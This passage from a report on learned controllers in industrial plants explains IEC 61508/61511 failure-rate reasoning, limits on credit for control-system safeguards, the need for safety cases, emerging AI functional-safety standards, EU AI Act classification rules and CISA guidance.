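The tenfold difference between A and B depends on the protection function having an independent one-in-100 chance of failing each time it is needed. But equipment often fails differently; a shut-off valve, for example, may seize without anyone noticing until the next test or demand. If staff test the valve once a year and it is out of order 1 per cent of the time on average, it seizes about once in 50 years. Each seizure can cause at most one accident before someone repairs the valve, so the accident rate can't exceed one in 50 years, however often the valve is needed. Controller B then causes an accident about every 56 years and A about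 every 136, a ratio of 2.4. IEC 61508 uses failures per demand only for functions that act no more than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often.

### How much credit the control system can take

IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508's approach to the process industries, does not allow designers to multiply many small risk reduction factors for safeguards that are part of an ordinary control system. If a filter, a fallback controller and an alarm in such a system each stop nine dangerous events out of ten, designers cannot use the formula to claim that together they stop 999 in 1,000.

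If a control system isn't built to the requirements for safety systems, engineers may not assume that it reduces risk more than tenfold as a protection layer, or that it causes fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If a fault in the control system started the problem, they may count at most one protection layer within it, and that layer has to be independent of the part that failed.

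Output limits, filters, fallback controllers and most alarms usually run in the ordinary control system. Suppose a policy causes ten dangerous events a year, and the only protection outside that system fails once in 100 demands. A designer who counts three safeguards within the control system, and multiplies a tenfold reduction in risk for each, expects one accident in 10,000 years. If the reduction credited to the whole control system is capped at tenfold, the estimate is one accident a century.

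The lowest failure rate that the standard allows for ordinary control is too optimistic for a new learned controller. Even if there were no dangerous failures in the four years at ENEOS Materials, that record would not rule out a rate of one every 1.3 years, which is almost nine times the standard's lowest rate.

Engineers who want more credit for a safety filter have to build it as a safety function with its own SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that the software carrying out a safety function takes on that function's SIL, and so does the rest of the program unless the designers can show that the two are separate. Putting the filter in the same program as the policy could therefore subject the neural network to requirements it has little chance of meeting. A small filter on separate hardware avoids this and is also easier to test.

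### Does a controller behind other barriers need a safety case?

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One could argue that a learned controller doesn't need one as long as it is never the only barrier against an accident. Plants already treat ordinary control in much the same way. Owners assume that PID loops and operators will sometimes fail, and they install protection to match instead of certifying each loop as a safety device.

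But the protection is designed for an assumed rate of demands. If that rate is one a year, someone has to show that the learned controller does not cause ten. With no demands, it takes three years of operation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one a year. A single demand in that time raises this to nearly five years. Simulated faults can provide evidence sooner, but that evidence has the weaknesses of any simulation.

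The protection also covers only hazards that somebody foresaw, usually with the old controller in mind. A temperature interlock, for example, does not stop humid air from corroding servers or constant small movements from wearing out a valve. A policy may also find a harmful combination of settings that the old controller never used, even though each setting is within its permitted range.

The claim is therefore right that the policy itself does not need the same certification as a safety function. But the owner still needs a safety case for the plant with the new controller, covering how often the controller will trigger the protection, which hazards the protection does not address, and which sensors, valves and computers the two share. This may take a few pages for a server room, but for a chemical reactor it would be part of the formal review that management of change already requires.

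### Standards for AI and functional safety

Neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 was written for learned controllers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. BSI, the British standards body, acknowledges that the existing general standards do not fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt it.

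ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was a first step towards filling this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. Most of the trials described here use the last arrangement. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

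Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will give examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that voting on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026. Until the new specification is final, engineers have to apply the older standards by analogy, which works better for the conventional safeguards around a policy than for the policy itself.

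### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the main duties for a controller in critical infrastructure apply only if it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

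A program that saves energy in a cooling plant does not have a safety purpose, so whether it is high-risk depends on what would happen if it went wrong. The regulation does not specify whether to assume that other safeguards work. Draft guidelines from the European Commission suggest that those safeguards should be taken into account. In one example, a system that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid is not high-risk because separate equipment handles the core safety functions. A fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, as is an AI-based pressure sensor in a drinking-water network.

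The examples closest to closed-loop control come from road traffic. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. This suggests that a learned controller could face stricter treatment when it moves from advisory mode to closed loop. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong traffic signal can injure someone within seconds, while a warm server room usually can't.

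The draft also narrows the range of facilities. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must be used in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or by a utility that provides electricity, gas, heat or water. The authorities must also have designated the operator as a "critical entity". The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another. Chemical plants are not on this list, though a controller there could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

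The main duties for critical infrastructure start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Separate requirements for machinery are due by then. Systems already in use when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Owners of a controller that retrains every night will need to know when retraining counts as a significant design change. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

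### Government guidance

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 covers a wider range of facilities than the EU's critical-infrastructure rules, but it is not legally binding. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* lists its four principles: understand the risks of AI, consider its use in the particular setting, establish governance, and build safety and security into the systems. The agencies warn of bypassed safety processes and of process models that drift over time. An owner who follows the guidance would have reason to record both, including each time staff disabled an interlock and how long it stayed off.
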